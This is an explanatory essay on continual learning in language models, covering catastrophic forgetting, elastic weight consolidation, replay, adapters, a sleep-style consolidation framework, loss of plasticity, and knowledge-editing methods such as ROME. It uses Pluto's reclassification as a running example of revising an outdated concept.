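Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them. Then they trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network no longer answered the old ones properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In another experiment, a network easily learned two lists of paired items when it trained on both at once, but when it trained on one list and then the other, it lost the first. The network could store both lists, so the loss came from training on them in sequence.

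An example with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how this happens. Suppose the loss on the old data is

$$L_{\text{old}}=5(w_1-1)^2+0.05\,w_2^2,$$

so that training on it ends at $(1,0)$, where the loss is zero. The old data depend heavily on $w_1$ and hardly at all on $w_2$. Now new data arrive with the loss

$$L_{\text{new}}=0.5\,(w_1+w_2-3)^2.$$

Any pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits the new data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the current loss fastest. The new loss depends on both weights equally, so both rise by the same amount, and training stops at $(2,1)$, where the new loss is zero. The old loss has risen from 0 to 5.05, almost entirely because $w_1$ moved. The point $(1,2)$ fits the new data just as well and would have raised the old loss only to 0.2, but gradient descent does not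 favor it because the new loss does not depend on the old data.

### Making important weights harder to move

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The network minimises

$$L(w)=L_{\text{new}}(w)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{*})^2,$$

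where $w_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training, $F_i$ is its importance to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. The importance comes from a quantity called the Fisher information, which near the bottom of the old loss equals its curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away.

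In the example, the curvatures are 10 for $w_1$ and 0.1 for $w_2$. With $\lambda=1$, the lowest point of the combined loss satisfies

$$(w_1+w_2-3)+10\,(w_1-1)=0,\qquad (w_1+w_2-3)+0.1\,w_2=0.$$

The pull from the new data is the same in both equations, so $w_2$ moves 100 times as far as $w_1$. The solution is about $(1.018,\,1.802)$.

| | Weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
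| Plain gradient descent | (2, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Penalty with importance 10 for both weights | (1.167, 0.167) | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | (1.018, 1.802) | 0.16 | 0.016 |

Protecting both weights equally also prevents forgetting, but most of the loss on the new data remains. Elastic weight consolidation does well on both the old and new data because one of the weights barely affects the loss on the old data. Large networks usually have many such weights, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected a good solution to a new task to lie near the solution to the old one.

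They found the same pattern in a real network that learned to read handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and an equal penalty on every weight kept it from learning the later ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the later tasks and remembered the earlier ones. They also trained a network on ten Atari video games in turn and scored each game up to a maximum of 1, which meant human level or better. Under plain training, the total stayed below 1 because learning each game destroyed the network's ability to play the others. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned several games, though its total was lower than that of ten separate networks.

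The two-weight example makes the method look better than it is, because there the penalty equals the old loss exactly, so the result is the same as training on both losses at once. In a real network the penalty only approximates the old loss. It treats each weight separately, but a loss can depend on a combination of weights, as the new loss above depends only on their sum. Separate penalties protecting that loss would resist raising $w_1$ while lowering $w_2$ by the same amount, although that change does no harm. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by adding noise only to combinations of weights that the estimates marked as irrelevant to a game. The noise should have had no effect, but it lowered the score, so the method probably leaves some important weights unprotected. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that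 the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that the penalty's suitability for longer sequences is disputed.

### When the old learning ought to change

A larger problem for revising concepts is that the penalty protects everything the old data supported, including what has since become wrong. Suppose $w_1$ carries a rule that no longer holds, and the new data call for $w_1=2$ through the loss $0.5(w_1-2)^2$. With the same importance of 10, training ends at

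$$w_1=\frac{2+10\times 1}{11}\approx 1.09,$$

which is 9% of the way from the old value to the new one. The new data would need ten times as much weight to move it halfway. Lowering $\lambda$ would help, but $\lambda$ applies to the whole network, so it would also weaken the protection of everything that is still correct.

The derivation of the method explains why. Kirkpatrick and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, with $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ for the two sets of data:

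$$\log p(w\mid D_{\text{old}},D_{\text{new}})=\log p(D_{\text{new}}\mid w)+\log p(w\mid D_{\text{old}})-\log p(D_{\text{new}}).$$

Elastic weight consolidation adds the old evidence to the new, which is appropriate when both concern the same unchanging thing. Decades of textbooks that list Pluto as a planet then outweigh a few reports of the vote in Prague because there are more of them. But the vote replaced the criterion, so the textbooks are no longer evidence about which bodies are planets. The method suits a model that has to learn to detect spam in Spanish without forgetting how to detect it in English. After a change of criterion, it can make an outdated concept harder to correct.

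### Replay, distillation and adapters

Replay is the oldest and most direct remedy for forgetting. The developer keeps some of the old training data and mixes it with the new, so every training step uses both. This restores the condition under which McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both of its lists. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the storage and computation it requires grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

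Replaying old data also reinforces outdated labels. But developers can read the stored examples, find the ones that label Pluto a planet, and correct or delete them. Nobody can pick out the corresponding entries in a list of weight importances. Developers who no longer have the old data sometimes have the model generate practice examples. This saves storage, but the examples will contain the model's current errors.

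Distillation preserves a model's answers instead of its weights or data. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and trains the new one on

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\,D\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $D$ measures how far the two models' predictions for an input $x$ differ. The weights can move anywhere as long as the predictions stay close. This requires running two models during training, and it protects only behaviour that the chosen inputs bring out. A developer could leave out questions about planets, so that nothing holds those answers in place, but would have to know in advance every question that the change affects.

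An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains a $d \times r$ matrix $A$ and an $r \times d$ matrix $B$, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$, and the layer uses $W+AB$ in place of $W$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights to train, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A developer can train one adapter per task and remove any that perform badly.

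Separate adapters prevent interference, but Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues (2026) note in *JumpLoRA* that such systems need either a label for each input's task or a procedure for choosing an adapter. An adapter with the new definition of a planet would help with the teacher's request for a rhyme about the planets' names only if the procedure identified the request as involving the definition. Merging all the adapters into $W$ removes the need to choose but brings back interference, because even a small adapter changes nearly every entry of $W$.

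Dragomir and colleagues therefore make the merged changes sparse. They keep an entry of $AB$ only if its size exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the network learns along with the adapter. They initially set $\tau$ so that the number of entries kept equals the number of trainable parameters in the adapter, which is one entry in 256 in the example above. Adapters for different tasks then overlap less. Because $B$ begins at zero, no entry would pass the threshold at the start, so they phase it in during training. Adding this step improved on two existing ways of training adapters in sequence. The reduced overlap can be a drawback when revising a concept, because the correction may need to change entries that an earlier task used.

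### Google's sleep framework

The most elaborate recent proposal, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, June 2026), combines several of these methods. The model alternates between a wake phase, in which it takes in new text, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or no new input and trains on text it generates itself. Two of the researchers presented the proposal to a wider audience in October in Google Research's *The sleep framework*.

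The design builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. An ordinary language model has two kinds of memory. Its attention layers respond to every new word but lose everything at the end of the context, while its other layers keep what they learned in training and never change afterwards. Behrouz and colleagues add a chain of blocks that update at rates between these two, say one every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. While the model is awake, the faster blocks serve as shorter-term memory.

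Each update to a fast block may overwrite what the block held, so the model enters a sleep phase just before the update takes effect. In this phase, it transfers the block's contents to the next, slower block in three steps.

1. The system computes the fast block's new weights but doesn't install them yet.
2. It makes a second version of the model, the student, which has those new weights and also a new low-rank "expert" in the slower block. (An expert is a sub-network that the model can switch on for particular inputs.) It freezes everything in the student except the new expert, and trains that expert until the student behaves like the model before the update, the teacher.
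3. It installs the new weights, switches on the new expert, and clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

This distillation is unusual because it goes from a smaller model to a larger one. The student writes text, and the teacher's predictions provide a target for each word. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student could absorb knowledge this way but still use it poorly. This resembles the inert representations that Lepori and colleagues found in models reading random walks. Behrouz and colleagues therefore also have the student complete passages that the teacher wrote, and reward it for matching the teacher's meaning and wording.

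In the second part of sleep, called dreaming, the model practices on text it generates itself. Dreaming adapts an MIT method called SEAL ("self-adapting LLMs"). As MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains, a model using SEAL writes its own training data from new material and determines the best way to train on it. In the sleep framework, the model writes several texts based on what it has just read, with a randomly chosen extra expert switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the model for writing those that improved a copy's test score.

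Behrouz and colleagues tested whether the framework can add knowledge. They trained models on encyclopedia passages, either one at a time or 200 together, and then asked questions about the passages without showing them again.

| | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
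| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from dreaming, the part adapted from SEAL. Without dreaming, the framework is only 2 to 4 points better than fine-tuning. The best version, which includes dreaming, is 2 to 3 points better than SEAL. On a set of visual puzzles, the framework succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, so the gap is less than one puzzle. On one competition mathematics exam, a model with 8 billion weights scored 79.2% with the framework, compared with 78.2% when the framework added no new experts and 76.6% with the best other method.

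The best evidence that sleep reduces forgetting comes from translation. Models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training data, one after the other. When it had to handle both languages, a model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains. A version with three stages of consolidation translated nearly as well as when it had learned each language separately, and more stages consistently helped. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. In other tests, where models sorted text into a growing list of categories, the framework was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation.

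These gains require extra computation, since sleep involves generating text and training many copies of the model. The model also grows. In practice a developer can include spare experts from the start and switch them on one at a time, but the spares can run out. Sleep clears the experts in the faster blocks, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to.

These tests added new passages, puzzles and languages, but none required a model to give up an answer that used to be right. The consolidation step may even work against revision, because it trains the student to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher that still has the outdated concept. If a model read about the 2006 vote while awake, sleep would have to preserve the correction and let the old classification fade, but the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. A test with redefined terms would show whether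 dreaming makes up for that.

### Networks that stop learning

All these methods are designed to limit the damage to what a network has already learned, on the assumption that it can still learn new things. Dohare and colleagues questioned this assumption by training networks on far longer sequences of tasks than usual.

The experiment used 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, paired at random, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next, stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder over time, and nobody tested the network on earlier ones, so a falling score could only mean that it was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear classifier,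 the simplest kind of network, and some did worse.

A second experiment separated loss of plasticity from forgetting in another way. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training it on all the classes introduced so far. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes, and by 100 classes the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

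A system can lose the ability to learn even when its environment doesn't change. In a simulation, a standard algorithm learned to make an ant-like robot walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the algorithm adapted less well each time. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot failed every time.

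In the failing networks, many units (the individual elements of a layer) had become dormant, or almost never active. Others had become near copies of one another, and weights had grown large. A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond in varied ways that training can build on. The failing networks had lost this variety over long training. Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation, a standard technique that constantly pulls all weights towards zero, often helped. Several other popular techniques made the problem worse.

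Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units. It trains the network in the normal way but also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. Take two units whose outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.3. If one has an activation of 2, it contributes $2\times0.5=1$, while one with an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05 and is the better candidate for replacement.

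Every so often, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect on the output until training changes those outgoing weights. This also makes the unit's score zero, so the algorithm exempts it from resets for a fixed number of updates to avoid resetting it again immediately. With a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update and 512 units in a layer, the algorithm resets only about one unit every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes and gave the best results on the pairs of photographs.

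Continual backpropagation isn't designed to prevent forgetting, and the formula suggests it could cause some. The score mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that matters only for a rare subject could score low during a long stretch of other material and be reset before the subject came up again.

### Whether larger language models escape

Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting word embeddings. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language. They repeated this cycle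 with fresh text, for up to 48 cycles in total.

After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and then discarded the copy. Vietnamese wasn't in the cycle, so it was new to the model each time.

At first, practice in other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese, and the largest improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually every model began to get worse. For the two smallest, the decline began right after the first cycle, while for a model with 83 million weights it began after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began,

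$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of $2^{0.8269}$, or about 1.77. Scale therefore postpones the loss, but each doubling buys less training per weight than the last.

For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested was a third of that size, but it agrees with independent work. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. They found no consistent sign of this in models with 7 billion weights after the same amount of training. For models of that size, the formula predicts a decline only after about 9 trillion tokens.

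The effect was small compared with the collapse of the walking robot. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had to smooth their measurements to find the turning points, because differences between the languages often hid the decline. The result is still a problem for anyone planning to keep updating one model indefinitely. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so avoiding abrupt changes in the training data isn't enough to prevent the decline.

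The cause remains unclear. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units became dormant, which fits what Dohare and colleagues saw. But the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. Growth in the weights and changes in the attention layers didn't consistently match the decline either. Resetting dormant units might therefore help only some language models, but the study didn't include a test of this. Training also pulled the weights of all the models mildly towards zero, at a strength common for language models, but this didn't prevent the loss.

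### Lost knowledge or lost access

A network that gives wrong answers to old questions has forgotten in the practical sense, but the knowledge may still be inside it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, measured the same trained models in three ways to find out. They separated each model into a backbone, which turns a text into activations, and a head, the final layer that turns the activations into an answer. The usual measure of forgetting is

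$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\right),$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after the model has trained on $t$ tasks, and $T$ is the total number of tasks. If a model scores 95 on a task just after learning it and 10 at the end of the sequence, that task contributes −85. Kim and colleagues computed this from the model's own answers, from a new probe fitted to the backbone, and from how well the activations for different labels formed separate clusters.

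The models learned 5 to 15 text-classification tasks in sequence. For generative models with no protection against forgetting, the measure based on their own answers averaged −86.7. Plain training also seemed to cause severe forgetting by that measure in classifiers such as BERT, but the new probe showed almost none. The clusters showed a moderate change.

The probe's result is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems. A probe fitted to a classifier's backbone before the classifier trained on a task scored on average less than 5 points below one fitted afterwards. The backbone therefore already had most of the necessary information from its original training, and a probe would detect it even if the model had retained nothing from the task.

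A second experiment answers the question better. Kim and colleagues took generative models at the end of the task sequence, froze the backbone, and retrained only the head. They compared plain training with three methods that use replay or distillation (L2KD, LAMOL_KD and PCLL). A model trained on all the tasks at once averaged 96.4%, which served as the ceiling.

| Training method | Accuracy at the end | After retraining the head | Share of the gap to the ceiling recovered |
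|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

Here the comparison with an earlier stage mostly supports the idea that knowledge survived. Retraining the head before a model had learned a task gave scores 71 to 76 points lower, on average, than retraining it just after. There were exceptions, including one model and collection where the difference was only 5 points, so good scores there are weak evidence of what the model remembered.

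Most of the apparent forgetting in these experiments was therefore the head failing to use information that the backbone still held. After plain training, retraining the head still left about a quarter of the gap. Of two collections of tasks that asked how two things in a sentence are related, one stayed about 44 points below the ceiling after the head was retrained, while the other had almost no gap left. Replay and distillation seem to have protected the backbone well but left the head biased towards recent tasks.

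Kim and colleagues retrained the head on data from each task just before testing on that task, so a user wouldn't get the recovered scores in practice. In a more practical version, they retrained the head once, with about one stored example per label. This raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points in the four cases they tried, so replaying a few stored examples to retrain the last layer can repair a good part of the damage.

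The same measurements also show a drawback of adapters, which is that they can limit learning as well as forgetting. On a collection of banking questions, training with LoRA changed the clusters about half as much as plain training did, with a forgetting score of −1.91 against −3.71. But learning a new task also improved the clusters less than half as much, by 2.70 points against 6.06. LoRA had gained stability by giving up plasticity. This was not visible in the models' own answers, where both methods appeared to forget almost everything. Across the models Kim and colleagues tested, those whose backbones kept more of the old tasks tended to gain less from new ones. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because the score just after learning a task enters the two measures with opposite signs. Larger models retained more, but their gains from new tasks increased less consistently with size.

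Information that survives retraining is useful when the old tasks still matter, but it may cause problems when the aim is to replace a concept. Suppose a developer trains a 2005 model on recent text until it answers that there are eight planets. If the new training changed mainly how the model reads out its answer, the nine-planet classification could remain in the backbone and resurface in a task that relies on it, or after further training. Kim and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens, because each of their tasks had its own labels and no new answer contradicted an old one. Edits that target a single fact may also leave the old concept in place. A developer could check for this with the test suggested earlier for two versions of ChronoBERT, which combines a newly trained probe with a change to the model's activations for Pluto.

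## Changing one concept and leaving the rest alone

Retraining acts on a whole network, even when only one concept is out of date. Several methods try to revise a single concept instead. A good revision of a model with a 2005 cutoff would make it call Pluto a dwarf planet. It would also update what follows from that, so the model would count eight planets and name Neptune as the farthest from the Sun. Everything else would stay the same, including the year of Pluto's discovery and the status of Mars. Researchers have tried editing weights, adding words, shifting activations and building models around named concepts, and each approach has a different shortcoming.

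### Finding a fact and overwriting it

Knowledge editing changes a few weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact or concept. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method, ROME (rank-one model editing), which relies on finding where the model recalls a fact.

To find the place, they ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they recorded every activation. In the second they added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model usually failed to answer "Seattle". In the third they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. If this made "Seattle" likely again, that activation mattered for recalling the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 points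 on average. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through the feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately.

ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table. The input is a key $k$, a vector that identifies the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value from which later layers read the subject's properties. ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then replaces $W$ with

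$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's key and $C$ summarises how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output becomes

$$\hat Wk=Wk+s(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Every other subject therefore receives the same correction, scaled by how much its key overlaps with the edited subject's key. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*=(1,0)$, a subject with the key $(0.1,\,0.99)$ receives a tenth of the correction.

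Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the original after practically every edit, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. On questions about similar subjects, it still ranked the right answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text describing him as known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than the original sentence, but the detail about the vaccine was made up.

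Editing worked best in roughly the same places where tracing had located the facts. This may not hold in general, since *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between the results of tracing and editing.

### Why Pluto is a hard case

The formula suggests that editing Pluto's entry won't change the model's answer to "How many planets are there?" The question doesn't mention Pluto, so its key may overlap little with Pluto's. Even a large overlap would push the answer towards "dwarf planet", which the correction encodes, rather than towards "eight".

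Questions about Pluto itself, including those about its moons and discovery, have the opposite problem. They all use nearly the same key, so the correction affects them at almost full strength. ROME limits this damage by penalising any change in how the model completes "Pluto is a". Meng and colleagues added the penalty to preserve the model's representation of what kind of thing the subject is. That makes sense for an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, but an edit that reclassifies Pluto has to change the same information that the penalty preserves.

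In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems for ROME and four other editors, using the language model GPT-J. For each edit, they listed related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. If an edit moves an athlete to a new team, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality shouldn't. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did. The editors also turned 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. This is much worse than what Meng and colleagues found, probably because they tested facts about other subjects, while these tests include other facts about the edited subject.

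The 62.5% figure may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that on the same kind of test, existing editors barely improve answers that don't appear word for word in the new fact, such as "eight" for the number of planets when the new fact is "Pluto is a dwarf planet". *PropMEND* trains a second network to adjust each weight change so that the edited model can also answer questions about the consequences. Huang and colleagues' method instead generates its own list of related facts with the help of logical rules, plans the changes to them together, and cancels an edit that looks likely to fail. They report improvements of at least 7%.

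Reclassifying Pluto also means removing it from the list of planets, and removal may present different difficulties from editing. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) compared editing with unlearning, which trains a model to forget something. Edits tended to alter related items by accident, while unlearning often failed to spread beyond its target.

### Moving a subject to another category

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) ran the closest experiment to the Pluto case in *TAXI*. They moved familiar subjects into new categories and then asked multiple-choice questions about the subjects' properties. For example, if a cobra became a kind of dog, it should bark. They tested the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 19 people, whom they asked to imagine the same changes.

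| | New category accepted | Right on properties that should change | Right on properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before editing | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Statement in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | not tested | 86% | 91% |

Guessing would score about 25% on properties, so ROME changed some of the consequences, but fewer than half. Adding a sentence to the prompt did slightly better without changing the weights. The model is old, and newer models may be closer to people. The test is also easier than the Pluto case in one respect, because it asks only about the subject that moved, while reclassifying Pluto also changes the number of planets, which is a fact about the category.

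When the astronomers in Prague changed the definition of a planet, Pluto's status changed too. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing a concept's definition in a language model also changes which examples the model places in that category. They replaced the definition of each of 452 concepts with that of another concept, then checked known examples. After editing with ROME, Llama 2 reproduced the new definitions with 92% accuracy, but only about a third of the examples left the category. After fine-tuning, it reproduced the definitions perfectly, but fewer than 1% of the examples left. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found the same weakness in ROME. It also found that the model's general abilities declined faster with each concept edit than with each factual edit.

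Some of this resistance to change is reasonable, as it was when Mishra and colleagues put shuffled definitions in prompts. A person who reads that "publisher" now means a very tall building might also suspect a mistake.

A model may also rely on different layers to state a rule and to apply it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, applied Meng and colleagues' tracing method to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and worked numerical examples on layers 13 to 15. Three other models showed a similar separation. Editing one layer could therefore change how the model states a rule without changing how it uses the rule in calculations.

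They responded by editing both groups of layers. Averaged over four models, this raised scores for applying the changed rules to numbers by 13.9 points over the best rival method, and scores for consistency between formula, description and example by 50.2 points. But a developer has to supply a new worked example as well as a new definition. For Pluto, that would mean writing both the three conditions and the verdict that Pluto fails one of them, so the method doesn't show that a model can work out the verdict from the conditions.

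### Whether artificial edits exaggerate the failures

Most of these tests use false facts, because a true one might already be in the model's training data. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that false facts conflict with everything else the model knows about the subject, which makes editing look worse than it is. One benchmark moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, though "United Kingdom" and "Europe" appear together in 120,340 Wikipedia articles. After that edit, it's unclear what the model should say about who might win the next European football championship.

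When they made false edits to such well-known facts, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. They describe the edits as fine-tuning in the main text but as statements in the prompt in the appendix. They also don't compare this figure with the model's score on the same questions before the edits. The low score is therefore weak evidence that contradiction caused the wrong answers.

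Their alternative benchmark consists of invented events from 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and a football World Cup, which contradict little that a model has learned. Editing should have done well on these events if contradiction were the main obstacle, but after 542 new facts, ROME scored 7.6% and a newer editor, AlphaEdit, scored 1.5%. Putting relevant facts in the prompt gave about 64%. Their own method, SYNAPSE, reached 74% by fine-tuning a model on news articles and questions that another model writes from the facts. The comparison puts the editing methods at a disadvantage because many of the people and places were new, so the model had no old association to overwrite. Meng and colleagues also designed ROME to change one fact at a time.

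Zheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100 false edits from an older benchmark, and these results show the trade-off most clearly.

| Training data | Right on consequences of the edits | Right on facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 54% |
| The edits | 76% | 10% |
| The edits and examples of unchanged facts | 77% | 52% |

So if the training is thorough enough, a model can change its answers to fit the consequences of even a false edit. But the model also changed most of the answers it should have kept, until the researchers showed it examples of answers to keep.

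Their objection is sound for tests of whether a model can learn news, but it is weaker for revised concepts, because a true revision can also contradict most of the model's training data. In a model with a 2005 cutoff, "Pluto is not a planet" conflicts with decades of textbooks, much as "the United Kingdom is in Oceania" conflicts with Wikipedia. An editing method that fails whenever an edit conflicts with related knowledge would also fail to update the model on Pluto.

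### A new word for a new concept

Disturbing other knowledge is much easier to avoid if the concept gets a word of its own. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a word to a model's vocabulary, freeze every existing weight and train only the new word's embedding. Each training example contains a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, a response $y^+$ that shows the concept and an ordinary response $y^-$ that doesn't. Training solves

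$$\min_{E_c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x,y^+,y^-)\right],$$

where $E_c$ is the new embedding and $x$ is the request. Let $r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$ measure how much more likely a response has become since training began. In the usual notation for losses of this family,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y^+)-r(y^-)]\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,r(y^+)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term favours the response that shows the concept over the one that doesn't. The second makes that response more likely in absolute terms, since the model could otherwise satisfy the first term by making both responses rarer.

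Gemma 3 4B learned seven concepts this way, including flattery, refusal and single-sentence answers. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, but for long answers it closed only 36%. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead worked far less well for this model.

The model could also describe some of what it had learned. When asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it included an odd one, "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" in ordinary English cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Developers could use such descriptions to check what a new word has come to mean, provided they test the descriptions as Hewitt and colleagues did.

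The model performs exactly the same calculation as before on any text that doesn't contain the new word, because the other weights are frozen and the model can't produce the word itself. None of the weight-editing methods comes with a guarantee this strong. The guarantee doesn't cover text that contains the word, where the embedding could have side effects as well as the intended effect.

The same guarantee makes the method a poor way to correct an old concept. A developer could teach the 2005 model a new word for "planet under the 2006 definition", but a teacher who asks for a rhyme about the planets will use the old word and get nine of them. Retraining the embedding of "planet" would change the rhyme, but it would also affect every other sentence containing the word, including those about what astronomers believed in 1990. It still wouldn't correct answers to questions that involve the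 concept without naming it, such as whether Pluto belongs in the same class as Mars. A new embedding is therefore better for adding "dwarf planet" than for revising "planet". The concepts in these experiments were mostly styles of answering, so the results don't show whether a new embedding can represent a definition with three conditions.

### Steering towards another year

Activations offer another place to intervene. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, shift a model's activations from one period towards another without changing its weights. They run the model on unlabelled texts from the training period $s$ and the target period $t$, average the activations at a given layer, and subtract:

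$$v_{s\to t}=\bar h_t-\bar h_s,\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha\,v_{s\to t}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. If the average activations are $(2,1)$ for 2015 and $(3,-1)$ for 2020, the steering vector is $(1,-2)$. With $\alpha=1$, a tweet's activations move from $(0,4)$ to $(1,2)$.

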